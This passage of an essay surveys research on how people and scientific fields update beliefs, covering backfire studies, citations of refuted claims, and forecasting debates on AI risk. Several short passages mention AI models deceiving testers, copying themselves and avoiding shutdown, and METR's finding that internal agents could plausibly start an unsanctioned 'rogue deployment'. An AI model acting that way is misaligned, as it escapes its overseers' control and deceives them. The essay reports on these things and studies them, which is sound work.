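The students stated their attitude only once, then reported how much they thought it had changed. To do this, they had to remember the old attitude, compare it with the present one and put a number on the difference. People irritated by a study may also say it strengthened their view simply as a way of rejecting it.

In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people again said they had become more extreme about capital punishment, but comparing their attitudes from before and after showed no polarization. On affirmative action, people didn't even report becoming more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from a more ordinary change, in which someone with no firm opinion forms a moderate one.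 They also argued that thinking about the subject produces such changes, whether or not people receive new evidence. If so, a week of discussing an objection might sharpen a research group's views even if nobody learned anything from it.

The other flaw is that every student read the same mixture, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock repeated the study online and got the original result: among 118 people who read one study on each side, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But these people were part of a 686-person experiment that randomly assigned participants to read mostly favourable evidence, mostly unfavourable evidence or a mixture. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, reading two favourable studies instead of two unfavourable ones raised support for capital punishment by 0.68 points on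 a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The opponents' shift is too uncertain to be strong evidence of a change, but neither side moved away from the evidence.

The 1979 experiment is good evidence that people judge studies by their conclusions, but it does little to show that mixed evidence pushes their views further apart. Jern and colleagues showed that even when people's views do diverge, they may have rational grounds for it.

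### The search for backfire

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea of backfire famous in 2010. They gave people mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had been found. Velez and Liu (2024) report in *Confronting Core Issues* that in a second study by Nyhan and Reifler, this happened only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue.

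Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect on a much larger scale. They tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired, even on the polarized issues where one would most expect it. An influential study had reported a similar effect, in which white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it falls disproportionately on Black people. In *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan, who had helped make the backfire effect famous, and colleagues could not reproduce this result in two attempts.

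Guess and Coppock ran two further experiments. In one, they surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control in June 2016, about ten days after what was then the largest mass shooting in the country's history. Support for stricter laws was 69% among people who read nothing, 72% among those who read that strict laws are associated with fewer gun deaths, and 62% among those who read that they are associated with more. In the other experiment, even people with extreme starting positions preferred a minimum wage about $0.71 higher after watching videos in favour of a rise, and about $1.54 lower after watching videos against it.

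Guess and Coppock acknowledge that such averages can hide backfire in some people. If a critique persuades eight people in ten and repels two, the group as a whole still moves towards the critic. Their experiments could therefore reveal backfire but not rule it out. They looked for it in groups defined by party, ideology, extremity and how much the issue mattered to them. They found only a faint trace, among people who thought gun control unimportant, and it was no stronger than one would expect by chance after so many comparisons.

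Coppock (2021) uses 23 survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel* to argue that opposed groups given the same information usually change their views in the same direction and by about the same small amount. Arguments for immigration make both its supporters and its opponents slightly more favourable to it, and arguments against it make both slightly less so. The groups still disagree afterwards because they started far apart.

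A debate can also seem stalled when both sides respond correctly to evidence. Suppose one AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% and another at 10%, and both read a reassuring experiment with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The first should lower their estimate to 65% and the second to 8%. Even if both do so, each may still think that evidence can't change the other's mind.

Coppock's claim covers information but not *group cues*, which are signals of what a person's own side thinks. Reminders of conflict may also work differently from arguments. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) drew the attention of 12,960 Americans to an economic or cultural conflict without giving them any news. They found that this increased disagreement on a range of political issues by 8 to 35%. An essay that opens by describing a war between "doomers" and "accelerationists" might therefore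 divide its readers before it presents any arguments.

### Attacking people's strongest views

Defenders of backfire reasonably responded to the failed replications that most people don't care much about the minimum wage, and that backfire might require a belief someone holds dear. This objection matters for AI researchers because many of them have built their careers around one answer. Velez and Liu tested it by asking people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments for or against that position. Participants were very sure of their positions, averaging 97 out of 100 in the first experiment.

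In the first two experiments, people read four short arguments and wrote down their thoughts about each. They were clearly biased, and in the first experiment they dismissed or disparaged 25% of the arguments against their view but only 9% of those for it. Yet they did not become more extreme, and where their certainty changed, it fell slightly. In the third experiment, 2,000 people read either an unrelated text or a paragraph-long "passionate rebuttal" of their view. The rebuttal lowered their agreement with their position by half a point on a seven-point scale but did not change their certainty. Agreement fell further among people who knew more about politics, which is the reverse of what theories of backfire predict.

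People can therefore treat an argument unfairly and still give it some weight, which is easy to miss when watching a debate. An engineer who spends an hour listing faults in a paper about AI risk may end up slightly more worried than before.

Polarization appeared when the arguments were hostile. In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to attack what the person had said. Someone who favoured free public college, for instance, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". Because so many people had already been at the top of the earlier scales, Velez and Liu also changed the questions, asking how willing people were to defend their view in public and to make sacrifices for it. Hostile arguments raised willingness to defend the view by 0.19 points and willingness to make sacrifices for it by 0.18.

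A fifth experiment compared polite and hostile arguments, with more mixed results. Hostile arguments again made people more willing to make sacrifices for their view, by 0.20 points, but no more willing to defend it in public. Polite arguments made people less willing to defend their view in public, by 0.22 points. They also made people 0.09 points more willing to make sacrifices for it, but that increase could be due to chance, as could its difference from the 0.20-point increase. Hostility probably does some harm, but the effect was small in the two experiments that looked for it. Both measured how much people would do for a view, which may increase after an insult even if their credence in it doesn't.

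A sceptic who calls safety researchers a cult, or a safety researcher who calls engineers murderers, therefore takes a risk that a blunt but civil critic does not. A collection of critiques that reprinted such insults would be a poor test of a community's beliefs.

### Conversations with an AI model

Unlike the experiments above, in which people read an argument but could not reply, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) let them respond. The 2,190 participants, all Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group chatted with it about something else. Belief fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and had not recovered two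 months later. This is a large effect for a short conversation, but the typical participant still believed the theory afterwards. About a quarter ended up below the midpoint of the scale.

Follow-up work in 2025 suggested that the effect came mostly from facts. It still occurred when people thought they were talking to a human expert, but largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to argue without factual evidence. How long the effect lasts varies with the subject. In a very large British study of political arguments, also from 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two fifths of the immediate effect remained after a month. They also found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

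Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that a model could also raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase.

The useful part of the design for a research community is that the model answered each person's own reasons. "The Best Case Against Us" answers objections its authors chose, so few readers will find the consideration that worries them stated in their own terms. AI risk is a harder subject than conspiracy theories, though, because nobody can look up whether a future system will escape control the way a model can look up how a building collapsed.

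### Imagining the opposite result

Biased evaluation remains a problem even if it rarely causes backfire, because people who discount opposing evidence learn too slowly from it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested two remedies using the capital punishment studies. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or a juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. Students told to be objective were as biased as those given neither instruction, while imagining the opposite result removed most of the bias.

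A likely reason is that most people already think they are being fair, so the instruction gives them nothing to change. The other instruction sets them a specific task. It resembles a remedy that Anderson and colleagues had suggested four years earlier but not tested, having people explain why the opposite of their theory might be true. The study measured polarization by the same weak self-reports as the original, so its evidence is stronger for the effect on how people judge studies than for the effect on polarization. Appeals to accuracy may still have some use. In Velez and Liu's second experiment, opposing arguments lowered certainty by 0.17 points on a nine-point scale among people told to set their feelings aside and focus on the truth, only slightly more than the 0.13 points among people told to think about what the arguments meant to them.

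The technique is easy to apply to AI research. A researcher who is alarmed when a model deceives its testers in an artificial scenario can ask whether they would have called the scenario too artificial if the model had been honest. A sceptic who dismisses the scenario as contrived can ask whether they would have cited the result as good news if the model had been honest. The technique works best before anyone knows the result, because the group can then judge the method without having to imagine a different outcome.

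### Too little movement

These experiments suggest that backfire, in which people respond to a critique by moving further from it, is rare. Most people who read an argument move slightly toward its conclusion. A community that checks only for backfire will therefore nearly always pass, even if it responds badly to critiques in other ways.

Suppose the twelve researchers agree that a certain experimental result would be half as likely if they were right as if they were wrong. When the result arrives, their average credence falls from 70% to 66%. They will probably feel open-minded for having moved towards their critics, but by their own estimate they should have fallen to 54%. They have discounted three quarters of the evidence, perhaps by making criticisms of the experiment that nobody would have made had it come out the other way. Or they may have fallen to 54% at first, then drifted back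 over the following months as they rehearsed the explanations they had built when they were at 70%. They might also stay at 70% and become surer of it, as Tormala and Petty's students did after resisting a message that they thought was strong.

All of this is entrenchment, even though it wouldn't count as backfire. Coppock's experiments can't detect whether people updated too little, because they show which way people moved and whether opposed groups moved equally, but not how far the information should have moved them. Two camps could update in parallel for years, each moving only a quarter as far as it should.

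## How scientific fields respond to refutation

The experiments described so far followed individuals for a few months at most. Research communities have years to absorb a refutation, and they can be reminded of it through journals, conferences and rivals. One way to see how well they absorb it is to check how later papers describe a claim that strong evidence has contradicted. Medicine has some of the clearest cases, because a large randomized trial can contradict a claim much more firmly than an essay can.

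### Medical claims after the trials

In 1993 two studies reported that people who took vitamin E had about 40% fewer heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Both studies were observational, so the people who chose to take the vitamin may have been healthier in other ways. A randomized trial supported the claim in 1996, but many later ones found no benefit. The most cited of these, the HOPE trial of 2000, ruled out a reduction of more than about 5%. By the end of 2004, a meta-analysis had concluded that high doses slightly raised the risk of death.

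Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies and classified 165 of them by their stance on vitamin E.

| Year of the citing article | Favourable | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Five years after the HOPE trial, half of the articles still supported the claim, but most of that support came from articles that did not cite the trial. Of the articles from 2001 and 2005, 10 of the 44 that cited HOPE were favourable, compared with 50 of the 68 that did not. (Another table in the paper appears to swap the numbers of citing and non-citing articles.) Some authors may not have known about the trial, and others may have chosen not to mention it.

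Specialists were slower to give up the claim than generalists. About 69% of the articles in specialty journals were favourable, compared with 20% of those in general medical journals. Tatsioni and colleagues suggest that specialists kept citing the old studies to support their own lines of research. Antioxidant researchers know more about vitamin E than general physicians do, but they also have more to lose if it doesn't work.

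Tatsioni and colleagues also checked two other claims, using articles published in 2006. One was that beta-carotene prevents cancer, which large trials had contradicted about ten years earlier. The other was that oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease, which a trial had contradicted in 2004. About 62% of the articles citing each claim still favoured it. Defenders of oestrogen had many counterarguments, but only one of the ten articles that favoured beta-carotene offered any, and the other nine didn't mention the trials. Ten articles are very few, but they suggest that supporters of a refuted claim may eventually stop arguing with the refutation and ignore it.

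The defenders of vitamin E gave many reasons why the trials might have missed a real benefit. They said that the trials had used a synthetic form of the vitamin, hadn't made sure that patients took it with fatty food, or should have lasted more than five years. They also said that the patients' arteries were already too diseased, or that the vitamin needed other antioxidants alongside it. Tatsioni and colleagues accept that many of these points may be valid, but note that so many different objections are also what one would expect from "a belief that is defended at all cost".

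Researchers are sometimes right to hold on to a doubted claim. In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes published an article in *Science* questioning whether observational studies could detect weak causes of disease. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* reviewed 53 of his examples and found that experts now widely accept about a quarter of the links he presented as doubtful, including those between alcohol and breast cancer and between radon in homes and lung cancer. But Taubes questioned a method in general, whereas the HOPE trial tested the vitamin E claim directly.

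### Rebuttals and failed replications

Critics can seldom run a trial, so they usually publish a rebuttal and hope people read it. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn (2011) studied what happened to seven prominent fisheries papers after other researchers rebutted them. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later authors cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that only 5% of the citations to the originals were critical, and that the papers were as popular after the rebuttals as before. Authors who didn't cite a rebuttal accepted the original uncritically. Some who did cite one wrote as if it agreed with the paper it attacked.

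Rebuttals did better in less famous journals. They averaged 7.2 pages there, compared with 1.7 in *Nature* and *Science*, and the extra space and more specialized readership may have helped. These results don't show who was right, since a rebuttal can also be mistaken. Hilborn had also written several rebuttals of a well-known fisheries paper, so the team was not neutral about whether people should read them.

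A replication is a stronger challenge, because it repeats the original experiment. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examines four cases in psychology where many laboratories jointly repeated a study with at least 23 times as many participants and found almost no effect. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The original 1998 experiment had 67 participants and found a very large effect of about two standard deviations. The replication had 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

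About 79% of the sampled articles that cited the 1998 study were favourable before the replication, and 77% were favourable afterwards. Only about one in five of the later articles mentioned the replication, and that share did not grow between 2017 and 2019. Researchers responded a little better to the replication on facial feedback, the idea that smiling makes things seem funnier. Favourable citations of the original study fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

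Across all the cases, 60 articles cited both the original and the replication but still favoured the original, and 31 of them gave a reason. Most articles, however, did not cite the replication at all. For ego depletion, Hardwicke and colleagues' figures imply that fewer than one in ten of the articles that still cited the original favourably gave a reason for setting the replication aside.

Few of the defenders were protecting their own work. Of the 45 articles that argued against a replication, three had an author from the original study and nine had an author who had worked with its first author, though matching names probably missed a few. A community can therefore keep defending a finding even when the people who discovered it take little part.

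Hardwicke and colleagues picked extreme cases, but *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* also found little sign that citations adjusted to the results of 95 replications from a large psychology project. Newer work suggests that failed replications are common in other fields too. According to the blog Replication Index, Tyner and colleagues (2026) found that only about half of the originally significant claims they examined replicated. The blog adds that some failures may be false alarms, in which a real but small effect didn't show up in a new sample. False alarms are less likely in Hardwicke and colleagues' cases, because those replications were large enough to detect small effects.

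### What citations can and cannot show

Studies that examine the text around citations show how citing authors use the original paper, but they sample only people who still cite it. A commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article pointed out that researchers in their own field stop citing a discredited paper and then have no reason to cite its rebuttal. These studies therefore miss researchers who changed their minds and stopped citing the paper.

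In 2005, half of the citations of the two 1993 vitamin E studies were still favourable, but medicine abandoned the claim faster than that figure suggests. By 2006, yearly citations of the studies had fallen to 20% of their peak, while citations of everything else the same journal published in 1993 had fallen only to 55%. If half of the remaining citations were still favourable, there were about 10 favourable citations in 2006 for every 77 in 1997. Ordinary ageing would have left about 42. Those who still wrote about the claim were disproportionately those who still believed it. Citations of the fisheries papers and the ego-depletion study did not collapse in this way, so the same explanation doesn't apply to every field.

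A favourable citation may also have nothing to do with the disputed claim. In 2006, Boris Worm and colleagues published one of the most contested fisheries papers, which projected that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, found that only 11% of 664 papers citing it mentioned the projection. In 2009, Worm and many of his critics, including Hilborn, published a paper together in which they expected stocks to recover in five of the ten ecosystems they knew best. Citation counts would not have shown this change of mind, which was the most important in the dispute.

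### Asking the psychologists

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, measured credences directly. The 1,096 participants, all at least graduate students in psychology, each read summaries of up to three published experiments before the replication results came out. They gave the probability that each effect was nontrivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. A year or more later, they read the replication results and answered again. McDiarmid compared their second answers with those a Bayesian model calculated from each person's initial estimates and the replication results, taken at face value.

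| | Average credence before | Average credence after | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should have lowered credence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should have raised credence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists' credence that an effect was real changed substantially and in the right direction, but decreases were only about 60% as large as the model prescribed, and increases about 40%. The shortfall is larger when measured in odds. A fall from 63% to 28% would be right if the results were about four times as likely with a trivial effect as with a real one, but under the model they were about 30 times as likely.

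The model may overstate how much people should change their beliefs, because it assumes that each replication directly tested the original effect. Someone who thinks the replicators changed something important should move less. But the gap persisted among people who rated the replication as high in quality and very similar to the original. Their average credence fell to 17%, compared with the model's estimate of 4%. The participants may also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open-minded, which would make the true gap larger.

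McDiarmid found little sign that people were protecting their favourite findings. Those who hoped an effect was real updated only slightly less than others who started from the same credence, and those who believed in an effect did not clearly judge the replication's methods more harshly after seeing an unwelcome result. Expertise in confirmation bias made no difference. Some of the shortfall in updating may just be poor arithmetic. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, only about 2% of researchers combined the results of four experiments as Bayes' rule requires.

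Half of McDiarmid's participants also predicted beforehand how they would respond to possible results. When the replication went against an effect, they had expected on average to end up at 31% and ended up at 28%. When it supported the effect, they had expected 70% and ended up at 80%. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), which describes the published version of the research, also concludes that psychologists were good at predicting how they would change. A research community that asks its members to write down such predictions can therefore expect fairly honest answers, though the changes they predict may be smaller than the evidence warrants.

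Psychologists in this study revised their views a lot, but oddly, the psychological literature barely changed. The most likely reason is that McDiarmid showed the replication to every participant, whereas most authors who cited the ego-depletion study never mentioned its replication. It is also easier to admit doubt in a survey than in a paper that builds on the doubtful finding. If attention is the main obstacle, a community could gain a lot just by attaching each serious critique to the work it criticizes, so that anyone who finds one also finds the other.

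### After eminent scientists die

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looks for this pattern in the life sciences. It identifies 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 small fields in which they had worked. It then compares these fields with similar ones whose leading figures lived on.

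After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have. People who had never worked with the star published about 9% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The number of non-collaborators' papers that ended up in the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase. Most of the extra papers came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the field before.

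The stars had rarely kept outsiders away directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist, since the effect was largest for the most accomplished stars. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter where the star's collaborators held influential positions, though these differences were often too uncertain to rely on.

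This supports only part of Planck's remark. Azoulay and colleagues measured who published, not what scientists believed, and they cite earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept major new theories. The newcomers worked on the field's central questions with ideas from elsewhere, and their papers did not necessarily contradict the star's views. They had moved over from other subjects, so they did not publish more overall. The deaths opened the fields to new people, which can change a field's conclusions even if no one in it changes their mind.

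The AI debate also has prominent figures on both sides, and a young researcher may decide that contradicting them isn't worth it. That would make a community look more united than it is, and publishing a steelman would do little to correct that impression if the same few people chose the objections. Inviting critics from neighbouring fields, and paying them for their time, might bring in some of the work that would otherwise appear only after those figures die.

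### Lakatos's test for a reply

Scientists are often right to keep a theory after the first contrary result, so a research community needs a way to tell a good defence from a stubborn one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one in 1970. He described a line of research as having a core of central claims, surrounded by *auxiliary assumptions* about instruments, conditions and other details. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change an auxiliary assumption. The change is *progressive* if it also makes new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be right. It is *degenerating* if it only explains the failure away.

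Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, so in 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed there was another planet, and calculated where it should be. Observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's predictions, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because each gave observers a place to look.

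By this standard, the defence that vitamin E needs more than five years to work is respectable if its supporters predict that a longer trial will find a benefit, and accept the result if it finds none. The defences are less respectable together, because someone who can appeal to the form of the vitamin, the patients' meals, their genes, their arteries or the length of treatment can explain away almost any trial. Each defence also gives up part of the original claim. A supplement that helps only certain people under certain conditions is much less useful than the one the 1993 studies seemed to describe, and supporters should lower their confidence in the broad claim even while they test the narrow one.

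Defenders of psychology findings that failed to replicate usually said that the replication had used different methods or that the effect depends on special conditions. Of the 58 counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected, 45 were of these two kinds, and only two questioned the replicators' competence. Hardwicke and colleagues call any explicit defence "progressive" because the defender at least acknowledges the contrary evidence. Lakatos's requirement is stricter, since the defender must name the special condition and show that the effect returns when it is present. More than half of the defending articles reported new data, but new data supports a defence only if it tests that defence.

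The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A theory that has made no successful new predictions for twenty years may make one next year, so scientists can't use the criterion to decide when to quit. Lakatos accepted that scientists may rationally keep working on a degenerating theory, but insisted that they be open about its poor record. A research community can do this by keeping a public list of its replies to critics, along with each reply's predictions and their deadlines.

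Both camps in the AI debate have replies that belong on such a list. When current systems behave well, someone who expects catastrophe may answer that they aren't yet capable enough for the danger to appear. That is fair if they name the abilities that would be enough and the behaviour they expect to follow. When a system deceives its testers, someone who expects AI to stay under control may answer that better training will fix the fault. They should then predict that the next version won't deceive testers, including in tests its developers haven't seen. If either prediction fails and the person who made it sets a new threshold, the new reply should go on the list beneath the old one.

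## What happened when people argued about AI risk under measurement

Specialists in the vitamin E dispute had large trials they could cite or ignore, but nobody can run a trial on human extinction. To learn how people respond to arguments about AI risk, researchers have instead brought opponents together, or presented one side's case to an audience, and recorded what people believed before and after.

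### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 89 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events, mostly political ones less than two years away. The other 80 were experts on AI, other threats to humanity or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, discussed them with one another and could earn rewards for giving reasons others found persuasive.

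The AI experts and superforecasters did little to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that might fall short of extinction, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

Critics offered several explanations for the lack of agreement. Scott Alexander, who wrote *The Cowpox of Doubt*, pointed out that many participants had probably never heard the arguments about extinction before, and that they had discussed AI alongside a dozen other questions. One participant said that team discussion had tailed off. Another complained that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. If these critics were right, a smaller group with better advocates and more time should have come closer to agreement.

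### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a project it called an *adversarial collaboration*. The term refers to a study that opponents design together, agreeing on how to interpret the results before they see them. In this case, the institute designed the procedure and the opponents helped choose the questions. The fullest account is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

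The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

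Participants argued on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
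| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Measured in percentage points, only the concerned group seems to have moved. Measured in odds, which better reflect changes in small probabilities, the concerned group's median fell by a quarter and the sceptics' median rose by a fifth. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, which is why their mean fell while their median rose.

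Among the 11 concerned participants, six lowered their estimates over eight weeks of debate with able sceptics, and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the language model GPT-4 was released that spring. One of these three had halved their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. The fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. So perhaps two of the 11 lowered their estimates because of something they learned or thought through in the debate. But people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds, and the project had no comparison group of similar people who spent those eight weeks reading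 the news.

Two features of the design made the sceptics harder to persuade than the hours they spent would suggest. They had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded, since anyone who had moved above 1% would not have qualified. Their starting estimates also left little room for a large change in percentage points. Other features made persuasion easier. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent introduction to the sceptics' case. The project was therefore a fairly generous test of whether the concerned group's case persuades careful outsiders, and a weaker test of the sceptics' case.

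*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the study published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle mentions only the limits of adversarial collaboration, while the original report's subtitle mentioned "the potential and pitfalls".

### Knowing the other side's case

The two groups seem to have understood each other's main arguments. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that their opponents thought alignment was technically difficult, progress was fast, and AI companies were under pressure to be careless. One sceptic wrote in the voice of a concerned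 participant, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

This falls short of an ideological Turing test because the organisers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. The summaries also have gaps. The sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group's summary has no heading for the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become that dangerous.

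Both omissions concern points on which the groups differed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned put the chance of AI causing extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The other omission reflects a difference in starting points. A sceptic multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for disaster and got a small number, as did a concerned participant who multiplied those of the steps needed for survival.

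The participants could mostly state the opposing arguments but still gave them very different weight. Some of this came from general attitudes to evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning about things nobody had observed, while the concerned thought history was a poor guide to something unprecedented. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts such chains on other subjects too. If its members trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The project didn't test this, nor did it test whether the sceptics also distrust such chains when they lead to reassuring conclusions.

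### What a crux is worth

People in an argument often name a crux that would completely change their mind but that they think will never happen. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions whose answers would matter on average, so they measured each question's *value of information*, the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty.

The measure begins with how uncertain someone is at a credence *p*:

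*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If *c* is the person's probability that the answer will be yes, then:

value of information = *H*(now) − [*c* × *H*(if yes) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(if no)]

In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, which would raise her estimate to 28%. The rule about expected evidence requires her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, to average 20%, so a "no" must lower her estimate to 15.7%. The researchers calculated every participant's "no" estimate this way, so nobody could claim that both outcomes would make them more confident. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 after the answer, a reduction of about 2%.

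At two per cent, Alice's question would have been among the concerned group's best. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions, and participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them. The most useful question removed about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and about 10% of the median sceptic's. Questions on some popular subjects of debate removed none of the median member's uncertainty in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

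A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people's views. The best question on this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the median pair, under the report's aliases.

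| | Chance of a "yes" | Catastrophe, before the answer | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Their combined forecasts give about a 22% chance that METR would find the abilities, so the gap between them should shrink by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure. If METR found the abilities, the two would move further apart. If it didn't, Yael would worry less and they would move closer together.

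Other pairs would behave differently. The median sceptic gave only a 1% chance of a yes, but a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A yes would reassure some of the concerned, since it would mean that testers had caught the problem in time. Even when people agree on a crux, they may disagree about what its answer means, and it is better to find this out before the answer is known.

### Where the METR question stands

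The deadline is four years away. The closest thing to an answer so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge.

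The 2023 question requires successful evasion outside the laboratory, whereas METR described only a minimal deployment that agents could plausibly have started inside a company, so the question still looks open. But METR has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so evidence from outside the laboratory is starting to appear.

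If the median sceptic now thinks a yes is 30% likely instead of 1%, and their other answers still hold, their estimated probability of catastrophe should already have risen from 0.1% to nearly 0.4%. The concerned group's estimate should hardly change, since its median was 25% after a yes and about 23% after a no. A definite yes would leave the two medians about 24 percentage points apart, almost as far as before, though it would cut the ratio between their odds from more than 300 to about 33.

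### Waiting for one's own side

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, each group found the most informative to be about whether people like its own members would change their minds. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

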